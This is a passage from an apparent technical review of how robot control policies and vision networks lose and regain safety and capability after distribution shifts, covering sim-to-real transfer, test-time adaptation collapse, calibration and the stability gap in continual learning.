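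*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) added a check that compares each action's predicted future cost with the remaining budget. After a few episodes, agents with this check earned more reward than SCARED's in four of five environments, with equal or lower average cost in all five. However, the paper's formal goal limits only the average cost over all test episodes, so safer later episodes can offset a dangerous first one.

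### Safety guarantees during adaptation

Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. Some researchers use it to try to prevent all violations during adaptation. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) allows violations during training in simulation, but requires safe exploration once the agent begins a real task. The paper then measures how much reward the agent loses while learning the task. If this works, safety never has to recover, so the safety lag is negative whenever reward takes time to recover.

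Guarantees of this kind don't always hold up in experiments. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Xu and Zhu, as guaranteeing safety at every point of adaptation. When Moeini and colleagues tested that method on the cheetah and ant, it earned relatively high rewards but did not reduce its violations over time, even though it could update its weights. The guarantee in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* assumes that the new task comes from the same range of tasks as the training. It would cover a robot that trained on floors of varying slipperiness and then met another such floor, but not a robot that trained only with all its legs and then lost one.

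## What do robot experiments and sim-to-real transfer show?

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking, so engineers usually train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot. This step, called sim-to-real transfer, changes the policy's environment because no simulator reproduces friction, motor delays and sensor noise exactly. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap.

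*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three physical robots. In every task, performance dropped on transfer from simulation to the physical robot. A robot arm that had learned to lift a cube in simulation found the real cube but often failed to grasp it. A model race car that had learned to park often overshot its goal.

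The usual defence is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's friction, masses, delays and noise during training so that the real robot resembles one more variation. This method needs many variations to work. As and colleagues trained one policy for a four-legged Go1 robot in 128 randomised simulations and another in 8,192. Both policies performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained in 128 was less stable and earned much less reward.

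Wide randomisation tends to produce robust but inefficient policies, as Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Suppose the warehouse robot has to stop within half a metre on every floor from dry to soapy concrete and can't tell the floors apart. It must then never exceed 1.2 metres per second, even on the dry floor, where almost 2 would be safe.

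### Frozen or adapting?

A frozen policy can stay safe on a real robot even if it loses some of its skill. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials of a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with a policy trained to limit its worst outcomes as well as its average ones. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the real robot, but the safety rate was about 99% in both.

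In this experiment, capability fell after transfer but safety apparently did not. A safety rate of 99.2% means about four unsafe trials in 500. The true rate of unsafe trials could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, so transfer could have doubled the risk without anyone noticing. The laboratory also had the same layout as the simulation, which kept the shift small.

The frozen policy will never regain the lost eight percentage points. Further training on the real robot might regain them, but it can also destroy what the policy has already learned, a failure that As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". In the algorithm they used, a critic network estimates the value of each action, and the policy moves toward actions with high estimates. After transfer, the critic still reflects the simulator's physics and overestimates the value of some actions. The policy adopts those actions, which takes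 the robot into situations where the critic's estimates are even less reliable.

The remedy is to let the critic catch up before the policy moves. As and colleagues show that the distortion in a policy update is at most about

β · C · qᴹ · (critic's error)

where β is the policy's step size, C measures how strongly the critic's error affects the update, q is the share of the error left after one critic update, and M is the number of critic updates per policy update. If q is 0.9, then 90% of the error remains after one critic update but only 12% after 20. With M at 20 and a smaller β, all three robots improved. When the policy changed at every critic update, none did. The arm reached an almost perfect success rate after roughly ten minutes of training.

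These experiments measured reward, while people reset the robots and handled safety. Slow policy updates protect an already safe policy, but they would also prolong an unsafe policy's violations.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) compares four ways of updating a safe starting policy in three simulated transfers. One existing method, HCPI, stayed safe but was so cautious that it barely changed the policy. The paper's own method, Dejavu, also met its safety requirement and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Dejavu tests a candidate policy before adopting it, and this test can require more data when the reality gap is larger. Adaptation may therefore take longest after the largest shifts.

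Policies that infer the conditions instead of retraining also need data from the real robot. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves a limit on how far such a policy can exceed its safety budget after transfer:

expected cost ≤ d + L · ε(N)

Here d is the budget, ε(N) is the average error in the policy's estimate of the conditions after N real observations, and L limits how fast expected cost can change with that estimate. Suppose d is 25, L is 10 and the error is 1 after 100 observations. The cost could then be as high as 35. If the error shrinks with the square root of N, as statistical errors often do, it takes 400 observations to lower this upper bound to 30 and 1,600 to lower it to 27.5. The actual cost may be well below the bound, but the bound itself approaches the budget slowly.

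### A robot arm with and without safety feedback

Josifovski and colleagues directly tested what safety feedback contributes during adaptation. A KUKA industrial arm started upright and used two joints to move its tip to a target and hold it there. The first joint could turn 150 degrees either way, and the second could turn 80 degrees either way. Reaching a joint's limit ended the attempt, which otherwise lasted ten seconds.

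At each step, the arm's reward was minus its distance from the target. Reaching a joint limit ended the attempt and added a penalty equal to that distance multiplied by the number of steps left, which is what the arm would have lost by staying where it was until the end. Without the penalty, the arm could lose less reward by reaching a limit than by continuing. For example, an arm 0.3 metres from its target with 50 steps left would lose another 15 points by staying there, but none by ending the attempt.

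The researchers first trained the policy in simulation on four targets together, with 200 updates of 64 attempts each. They added 20% noise to the observations and varied the stiffness and damping of the joints between 10 and 1,000. Then they adapted the policy to one target at a time, with ten updates of ten attempts per target, and cut the cost limit from 0.12 to 0.012. They did this both on the real arm and in a simulation matched to it, with five random seeds.

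Two of the five strategies used elastic weight consolidation to keep the policy close to the pretrained one.

| Strategy | Feedback | Kept close to the pretrained policy? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | None (frozen) | – | Reached joint limits on some targets |
| Domain adaptation | Reward | No | Slightly more reward, but ran into joint limits and did not recover |
| Continual domain adaptation | Reward | Yes | The same |
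| Safe domain adaptation | Reward and cost | No | Met the stricter limit on average and adapted quickly, but did worse on other targets |
| Safe continual domain adaptation | Reward and cost | Yes | Met the stricter limit on average and adapted more gradually, but kept its skill on other targets |

When trained on reward alone, the arm learned to move faster and overshot the target, which took it into the joint limits. Its capability improved, but its safety got worse and did not recover, even though the policy stayed close to the pretrained one. This result is strong evidence that safety may never recover if the objective omits it, although the reward in this task may have made the problem worse by letting the arm escape further losses.

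When cost was part of the objective, the learning algorithm prioritized safety. Each update only reduced cost when cost was above a band around the limit, and only increased reward when cost was below that band. Within the band, the algorithm combined the two kinds of update and removed the parts that conflicted. So the arm's reward improved once its cost was back within the limit. On the same arm, a different algorithm could have improved reward first and brought cost within the limit later.

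The arm became safe mainly by approaching targets more slowly or staying away from targets close to the second joint's limit, which lowered its reward somewhat.

Elastic weight consolidation, which keeps the policy close to the pretrained one, slowed the return to safety on targets where the pretrained policy had performed poorly, because it protects old behaviour whether or not that behaviour is safe in the new conditions. But without this protection, the arm became too specialised and began each new target with a much lower reward. Only the strategy that combined safety feedback with this protection beat the frozen policy on reward and cost combined across all four targets. This strategy may therefore suit a robot whose old conditions return, such as one that works through the seasons, even if its first recovery is slower.

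Josifovski and colleagues plot these curves but don't calculate recovery times. Those times would be coarse because there are only ten updates per target.

They also tried the last strategy on a harder task, in which the arm had to grasp a five-centimetre box on a stand without hitting the stand or a joint limit. After ten updates, each using ten attempts, grasping success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and average cost per step fell from 0.1 to zero. In the matched simulation, success rose from 20% to 40%. All these rates are multiples of 20%, as they would be if each of five seeds was tested once. In that case, the real arm succeeded in one of five tests before the updates and three of five after. If those four successes were spread at random across the ten tests, the later five would include at least three of them about 26% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could easily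 be luck.

### From the X-15 to learned adaptation

Control engineers encountered the dangers of partial adaptation in the 1960s, when NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket plane that climbed to the edge of space and fell back into thick air within minutes. One of the three aircraft had the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gains. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the controller raised the gains until it detected oscillations of about half a cycle per second, a sign of approaching instability, and then lowered them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, and its advantage was clearest during re-entry, when conditions changed most.

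On 15 November 1967, a motor in a wing-mounted experiment disturbed the electrical system a minute after launch. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin almost three minutes later. The plane came out of the spin after half a minute, but into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces between their limits at full speed. The plane broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

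Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented them by switching the system off. But they also blame untested equipment, a confusing display and a ground crew that kept reassuring him while the data showed faults. Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96's gain adjustments could not compensate for the loss, but a modern adaptive controller recovered. However, their simulated plane never came out of its spin, so the simulation is a poor guide to the last half-minute of the flight.

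*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA did not abandon adaptive control afterward, and the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

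In the decades after the accident, researchers concentrated on adaptive controllers with proofs of stability. As Vernade and colleagues describe, much of this work consists of finding a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that never increases while the system runs. Such a proof still allows a dangerous transient. Suppose a joint is following its intended motion exactly when a shift changes one coefficient in its dynamics by Δ. A standard adaptive controller corrects its estimate of the coefficient at a rate γ and has the Lyapunov function

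(tracking error)² + (estimation error)² / γ

Just after the shift, the tracking error is zero and the estimation error is Δ, so the sum is Δ²/γ. Although the sum can't grow, the tracking error can rise to as much as |Δ|/√γ while the estimation error shrinks. With Δ at 2 and γ at 4, the joint may stray by as much as 1 unit. A provably stable system can therefore still cause a collision if there is an obstacle 0.5 units away.

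Raising γ to 100 would lower this ceiling to 0.2. But the proof assumes that the model is accurate apart from the unknown coefficient. Real motors have delays and limited force, and a controller that corrects too aggressively can start to oscillate.

Later robots prepared for change by learning in simulation. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits computed in advance. After damage to a leg, it tried promising gaits until it found one that worked, usually in under two minutes. Instead of searching, OpenAI's cube-solving hand (2019) and *RMA* (2021) used networks that were trained in widely randomised simulations and inferred the new conditions from recent experience. All three projects mainly measured how well the robot regained task performance.

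### Small corrections to a frozen policy

Jayasinghe and colleagues compared classical and learned adaptation under the same shifts. Their own method keeps the trained policy frozen and adds a limited correction to its output:

action = frozen policy's action + u, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

The correction u learns from errors during the run. It gets stronger when reward drops below its old level and weaker as reward recovers. The controller reduces the correction where it opposes the frozen policy's command to a joint.

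In the main test, a simulated Go1 robot walked for 5,000 steps. At step 500, either friction rose to 2.1 times its original value or motor strength fell to 76% of its original level. Each condition had 30 trials. In the table, the average level is a method's reward after the shift as a share of its reward before the shift, and the half-recovery time is the number of steps needed to regain half of the lost reward. MRAC (model-reference adaptive control) and RLS (recursive least squares) are the classical methods.

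| Method | Friction: average level | Friction: half-recovery | Friction: total reward | Motors: average level | Motors: half-recovery | Motors: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0.934 | ≥ 4,500 | 17,233 | 0.437 | ≥ 4,500 | 9,562 |
| Frozen policy with limited correction | 0.973 | 189 | 18,783 | 0.664 | 3,962 | 13,520 |
| Frozen policy with MRAC | 0.496 | 4,361 | 10,595 | 0.372 | 2,442 | 8,439 |
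| Frozen policy with RLS | 0.529 | 4,102 | 11,164 | 0.402 | 2,230 | 8,961 |
| Continued training | 0.432 | 4,356 | 9,470 | 0.384 | 3,802 | 8,651 |
| RMA | 0.892 | ≥ 4,500 | 20,246 | 0.642 | ≥ 4,500 | 15,208 |

Under higher friction, the frozen policy lost only about 7% of its reward but never regained half of that loss. The limited correction regained half of its lost reward in 189 steps. The classical controllers and continued training lost around half of their reward or more, far more than the frozen policy, so most of their loss came from the attempt to adapt rather than from the friction.

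Under weaker motors, the classical controllers regained half of their loss at least 1,500 steps sooner than the limited correction but earned much less reward. They reached the halfway mark sooner partly because a deeper drop lowers that mark. A robot that drops to zero has to reach only 0.5, while one that drops to 0.43 has to reach about 0.72. The limited correction settled at 0.67 on average, and a robot at that level could fall short of 0.72 while walking far better than one that had just passed 0.5.

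MRAC's final level averaged 0.39, which is below the halfway mark unless reward fell below zero at its lowest point. Many of its runs must therefore have crossed the mark and dropped back, or never reached it. MRAC's total reward also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3,719, compared with 150 for the limited correction. Some MRAC runs probably recovered quickly while others failed badly, and an average recovery time doesn't show that difference.

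RMA received more total reward than the limited correction under both shifts because it started from a higher level, although it never regained half of the reward it lost. RMA had also trained with varied dynamics, while the policy that the correction adjusted had trained only under normal conditions.

Restraining the correction made recovery faster. Under higher friction, an unrestrained correction never regained half of the lost performance. Regaining half took 3,834 steps when the correction's size was limited, 448 when the correction was reduced where it opposed the frozen policy, and 189 with the full set of restraints. Giving the fully restrained version four times as many features to learn from lengthened the average time to 339 steps.

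The researchers also tested a real ViperX robot arm with weakened motor commands. The correction shortened the half-recovery time by 19.5%, from 498 steps to 401. This was the best hardware result from a test with repeated trials, but the evidence is weak because the 97-step difference is about as large as its standard error (ten trials per method, with standard deviations of 244 and 186). When the motors instead ignored small commands, the time fell only from 556 steps to 528.

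All these recovery times measure reward, not violations. Jayasinghe and colleagues also report crash rates for combined shifts. The correction reduced crashes when a severe loss of motor strength coincided with higher friction, but a crash rate for the whole run doesn't show when safety recovered. Under the most severe motor shift, the robot failed with or without the correction. The limit on u restricts only the correction, not what the robot does. Since the correction gets stronger only when reward drops, it would not respond if the robot walked at full speed but too close to people.

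### Falls while a robot adapts

A few recent studies record falls or other safety problems during adaptation. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, compared ways of retraining a four-legged Go2 robot to trot and jump. Their method leaves the trained weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to each layer:

W = W₀ + BA

With the simplest version, B is a single column and A a single row. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs then has 512 numbers to learn instead of 65,536. A separate recovery policy takes over when the robot tilts too far. These are the average numbers of falls and crashes during retraining, over four runs:

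| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain all weights, without the recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| Retrain all weights, with the recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Learn only the small addition, with the recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The counts probably come from a transfer between two simulators, not from the real robot, and the paper's text gives different numbers for jumping (27 instead of 17.5, and zero instead of 2). The counts still illustrate why reward can't stand in for safety. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the reward curves with and without the recovery policy were almost identical, although the recovery policy roughly halved the number of falls in the trot. The comparison on the real robot covers only reward. An hour of training there raised the jumping reward from −19 to −7 with the small addition, while full retraining levelled off near −15.

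Daneshmand and colleagues warn that a safety estimate learned in simulation is subject to the same reality gap as the policy. They found that when the boundary between safe and unsafe states was learned only in simulation, it often did not match the real robot, so their recovery policy uses a safe region defined by people. This supports the idea that outdated safety estimates can delay the recovery of safety.

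In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) fitted a real Go2 robot with human shoes. The robot had learned to walk barefoot, and in shoes it walked backward at only a third of the commanded speed. The researchers froze its roughly 190,000 trained parameters and trained about 5,600 new ones. After 30,000 steps, or about ten minutes of movement, the robot reached 83% of the commanded speed. It had not left its workspace or needed an emergency stop, partly because the commands always directed it toward a point inside the workspace.

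In simulation, the researchers tested four other kinds of footwear, including skates. Adaptation reduced the average fall rate from 55.4% to 6.3%, although the reward during adaptation covered only how well the robot followed its commanded velocity. The KUKA arm, by contrast, became less safe when it adapted on reward alone. The results differ because a fallen robot can't follow its commanded velocity, so the velocity reward also discourages falling. The fall rates were measured before and after adaptation, so they don't show whether safety or capability recovered first.

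In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a one-tenth-scale car moved from simulation to the real world and evidently stopped behaving erratically well before it regained its full performance. The transfer happened at step 10,000, and the car's behaviour became stable after about 10,000 more steps, or eight minutes. Its reward returned to the level in simulation just after step 50,000, which would be about 32 minutes after the transfer at the same pace. This hints that safety may recover before capability, but it was a single experiment, and stable driving is not the same as safe driving.

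Such experiments would be more informative if they reported "falls-to-success", a measure from *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on simulated robots. It is the number of falls before average reward reaches a set level and stays there. Researchers who already record reward and falls could calculate it without further trials. The count ends once capability has recovered, so they would also need the fall rate after that point to find out whether safety had recovered by then.

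## What happens when a deployed neural network updates itself?

Unlike a robot that retrains on reward, a deployed neural network that processes camera images usually gets no measure of how well it is doing, because nobody labels the images it receives. If fog covers the lens, the network may start to make mistakes without any signal that shows which answers are wrong. Test-time adaptation tries to recover the lost accuracy by updating the network on the unlabelled images as they arrive.

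Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the method on which much of the later work builds. It relies on entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right, so Tent uses low entropy as a substitute for correct labels.

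Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The parameters it trains there make up less than 1% of the total. Each batch of images goes through four steps.

1. Each normalisation layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its input over the batch, in place of the values from training. It then turns an input x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β.
2. The network predicts a class for every image in the batch.
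3. Tent computes the average entropy of these predictions and moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. The new γ and β take effect with the next batch.

Most of the improvement comes from the new means and standard deviations. On the most heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage, a network without adaptation got 40.8% of the images wrong. Updating only these statistics cut the error to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. In that test, Tent adapted to all the images before making its final predictions. On the larger ImageNet-C, it adapted as the images arrived and had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone.

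Tent can also make a network less accurate. When Wang and colleagues tested a network trained on handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers, its error rate was 71.3% without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent.

### How confident errors spread

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera network has to decide whether the path ahead is clear, and a person is standing in the way in each of three foggy images. The network gives "clear" a probability p of 82%, 73% and 43%, so it is wrong about images A and B and right about image C. To keep the arithmetic short, let the adaptation change only one number β, which it adds to the score z = log(p/(1 − p)) of every image. With a step size of 1, the update that lowers the average entropy is

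β ← β + average of z·p(1 − p)

An image pushes β up if the network leans towards "clear" and down if it leans towards "person". The three pushes are 0.22, 0.20 and −0.07, so β rises by their average, 0.12. Repeating the update on the same images gives these probabilities of "clear":

| Updates | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 73% | 43% |
| 1 | 83% | 75% | 45% |
| 2 | 85% | 78% | 49% |
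| 3 | 87% | 80% | 52% |

After three updates, the network misses the person in all three images. But the average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.53, as the method is designed to make it do.

A prediction changes the network most when its confidence is about 82%. It has no effect at 50% and almost none near 100%, so moderately confident errors do the most damage.

The same arithmetic explains why Tent often helps. If the path had been clear in all three images, the update would have corrected the network's only mistake. But if only image C had contained a person, the network would have started with three correct answers and ended by missing the person. An update can therefore make the network mistake a rare class for a common one, even when every confident prediction is right.

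Several methods are designed to prevent this. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SHOT, which lowers the entropy of each prediction while raising the entropy of the batch's average prediction, so that the network keeps using all its classes. In the example, raising the average's entropy pushes β down by 0.13, slightly more than the 0.12 by which lowering each prediction's entropy pushes it up, and image C stays correct. But it also pushes the predictions towards an even split between "clear" and "person", which is wrong for a camera that mostly films an empty floor.

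### Early gains and later collapse

Adaptation helps quickly, but the damage it causes can take much longer to appear. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) studied ETA, a refinement of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions. Starting from the original weights, ETA reached its best accuracy on each new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates. Its accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen.

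Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, to see where such declines end. The type of corruption changes gradually, as when fog turns to rain, while the difficulty stays roughly constant. They define collapse as accuracy below that of the same network without adaptation. The table compares the usual test with the long streams of medium difficulty.

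| Method | Accuracy, 750,000 images | Accuracy, 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb (an ETA-style update with regular resets) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA was the second-best method on the shorter test and the worst on the longer one. EATA maintained its accuracy on the longer test, but with a vision transformer, a different type of network, its accuracy collapsed to 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. The size of the weights was not a useful warning sign, because they grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed.

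RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, which happens about 117 times on a long stream. Each reset discards what the network has learned about the current conditions, and the network then takes roughly 200 updates to adapt again. This lowers average accuracy only slightly, but a robot in thick fog would return to its unadapted vision on schedule, however dangerous the situation is. More frequent resets make this worse. In tests on separate corruptions, resetting every 125 updates instead of every 1,000 lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 42.1%.

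These tests also pause the stream of images while the network computes its update, whereas people in a warehouse keep walking. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, therefore had images arrive at a constant rate. A method that takes three times as long as the interval between batches can adapt only to every third batch, and the network processes the others with its latest weights.

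Tent is about that slow, and its error on ImageNet-C rose from 57.3% to 61.6% when the data stream no longer paused for updates. Error rose from 56.2% to 63.4% for SAR, a more elaborate method from 2023, but fell from 59.9% to 59.1% for the older SHOT. SAR therefore outperformed SHOT only when the stream paused. At Tent's speed, a method that needs 200 updates to reach its peak takes 600 batches to get there, which triples the length of its adaptation window.

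Later methods tried to stabilise adaptation with a "teacher", a second copy of the network that provides the answers from which the adapting "student" learns. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

teacher ← 0.999 · teacher + 0.001 · student

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that this only postpones the collapse. After n updates, the original weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher, or 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, and it passes their mistakes on to the next one.

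The researchers tested four such methods on five long streams and with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, accuracy ended at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted network. When they froze the teacher at its original weights and let only the student adapt, this happened in three. Freezing the teacher also limited some students' gains. CoTTA, one of the four methods, reached 52.8% on a repeated ImageNet-C stream with an ordinary teacher, but only 35.4% with a frozen one.

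Resetting is still hard to beat. In this 2026 comparison, the resetting method RDumb had the highest average accuracy with batches of 64 images, at 53.3%, while the best method with a frozen teacher had 50.4%. With batches of ten, RDumb fell behind, with 46.2% to the frozen-teacher method's 48.8%.

An adapted network can also lose old abilities while its overall accuracy stays high. Sójka and colleagues counted the images that the original network classified correctly and the adapted one got wrong. For CoTTA, this number kept growing as the stream repeated, even where CoTTA was more accurate than every other method. A robot whose vision improves on average can become more dangerous if the newly misclassified images show people.

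### Does confidence stay reliable?

Many systems act on how confident a network is, not just on its answer. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers that it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into confidence bands and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

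where n_b is the number of predictions in band b and n is the total.

Calibration can matter more for safety than accuracy does. Suppose the robot keeps driving only when the network is at least 90% confident in its answer, and otherwise stops to look again. Out of 1,000 foggy images, the unadapted network gets 700 right and is at least 90% confident in 400 of its answers, 20 of which are wrong. After adaptation, it gets 800 right and is at least 90% confident in 900, of which 150 are wrong. The adapted network is more accurate, but the robot acts on 130 more wrong answers.

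Tent pushes networks in this direction because it raises their confidence whether or not their answers are right. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with one constant type of noise. The calibration error rose steadily during the run and ended three times as high as it began. Wang and colleagues had found large gains in accuracy on the same benchmark, so accuracy can evidently improve while calibration worsens, although the two groups ran separate experiments.

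*MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tracked accuracy and confidence in the same runs, which used heavy fog from ImageNet-C. Under Tent, the network ResNet-34 stayed overconfident throughout. EfficientNet-B0 stayed underconfident, which in a robot would cause needless stops rather than collisions. The gap between confidence and accuracy did not close for either network as adaptation went on, so neither recovered during the stream, if recovery means that confidence matches accuracy again.

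Some of this damage can be detected without labels. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) compares the predictions of adapted vision-language models, which match images with text, with those of the original models. Calibration worsened mainly in predictions that adaptation had made more certain, and it worsened more where certainty had risen more. Predictions that had not become more certain showed no consistent pattern. A system that keeps a copy of its original network could therefore treat a sharp rise in certainty as a warning.

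Other remedies test how easily a prediction changes. Nam and colleagues vary an image's style inside the network by changing the mean and spread of its early features, then measure how often the answer stays the same. They base a new confidence estimate on this frequency, which reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional corrections. Kim and colleagues add random noise to the network's last layer and give less weight in the update to predictions that change. This improved both accuracy and calibration, so there isn't necessarily a trade-off between them.

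Making a system more certain should also weaken its ability to reject unfamiliar inputs. If the robot stops whenever entropy exceeds a threshold, and Tent lowers the entropy of every prediction, the robot will stop less often for objects it never learned to recognise. It could regain its accuracy on familiar objects while losing this protection.

Accuracy on rare groups should also be measured separately. If ten images in 1,000 show a person, a network that misses all ten loses only one percentage point of accuracy. A robot's camera also rarely records a balanced mix of images, since it may film an empty aisle for several minutes. Sójka and colleagues simulated such streams by placing images of the same class close together, and accuracy fell as the grouping increased. Their frozen teachers reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. A useful test would report the share of people missed in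 each batch alongside overall accuracy.

### Old skills can disappear and come back

Labels remove the risk that a network learns from its own mistakes, but training on new labelled data still disrupts its performance temporarily. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named this disruption the stability gap in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*. Researchers had usually tested a network's old skills only after it finished learning each new task. De Lange and colleagues tested them after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks dropped steeply at the start of a new one, then partly recovered.

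In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 types of object, five at a time, while also training on stored examples from earlier tasks. At the end of training, its average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%. But when the researchers averaged the network's lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training, the result was 0.5%, below the 1% expected from random guessing. When they tested the network only every 1,000 updates, the same average was 3.6%.

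The gap between the network's lowest and final accuracy grows with the size of the change. In another experiment, the network learned to read handwritten digits at one angle, then at a second and a third. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The average low point fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%, so comparing only final results would have missed most of the difference.

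De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance between two gradients, the directions in which the new and old tasks pull the weights. When a new task begins, the network has just finished learning the old one, so its error on the stored examples is close to its minimum and their gradient is almost zero. The new task has a large gradient, so it almost entirely determines the first updates. The old task's gradient becomes large enough to repair the old skill only after those updates have damaged it.

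A network with two weights, x and y, is enough to show this. Suppose the robot keeps its distance from people if x = 0, whatever y is, and finds its way around a new shelf layout if x + y = 1. The losses are x²/2 for the old skill and (x + y − 1)²/2 for the new one. Training starts at x = y = 0 and minimises the sum of the two losses with a step size of 0.5.

| Updates | x | y | Old loss (distance) | New loss (layout) |
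|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At the first update, the old loss has no gradient, so the new loss moves x and y by the same amount. The robot is worst at keeping its distance at the moment it masters the new layout. Training then moves x back towards 0 and y towards 1, where both losses are perfectly satisfied. Both losses were part of the objective throughout, and the robot could have reached the same end point without any loss of safety by changing y alone.

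Elastic weight consolidation has the same weakness. At the first update, the weights have not yet moved from their saved values, so its penalty has no effect. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with this method too. This may partly explain why the agents in *SafeAdapt* lost their safe behaviour under it, although that experiment tested them only after adaptation.

### Replaying everything is not enough

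If the gap came from having too few old examples, storing all of them would close it. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested this in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* by training on the complete data of every task so far. Here "lowest" is the average of each earlier task's lowest accuracy, and "final" is the average accuracy over all tasks at the end.

| Test | Some old data: lowest | Some old data: final | All old data: lowest | All old data: final |
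|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 83.1% | 91.9% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100, new examples of known categories | 33.2% | 48.6% | 42.9% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes | 12.4% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 32.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, new classes | 8.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 28.1% |

Full replay raised every figure, but the low points were still about ten percentage points below the final results. Some of that difference is noise, since the lowest of many measurements falls below the average even when the underlying accuracy is steady. But accuracy also drops sharply just after each new task begins, which noise doesn't explain.

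Hess and colleagues conclude that the path of training matters as well as its objective. They tried to improve the path with GEM, which alters any update that conflicts with old tasks. With partial replay, GEM raised the low point on the rotated digits from 83.1% to 84.1%, but lowered the low point on the first CIFAR-100 test from 33.2% to 7.2%. When the network was trained on each new image only once, with a smaller step size, there was no clear gap on the photographic tests even without GEM. The gap is therefore not inevitable, at least in supervised learning.

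The stability gap can also occur without a changed environment. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) split a single dataset into random portions, trained on them one after another, and still saw the gap. This is another reason to include a control without a shift.

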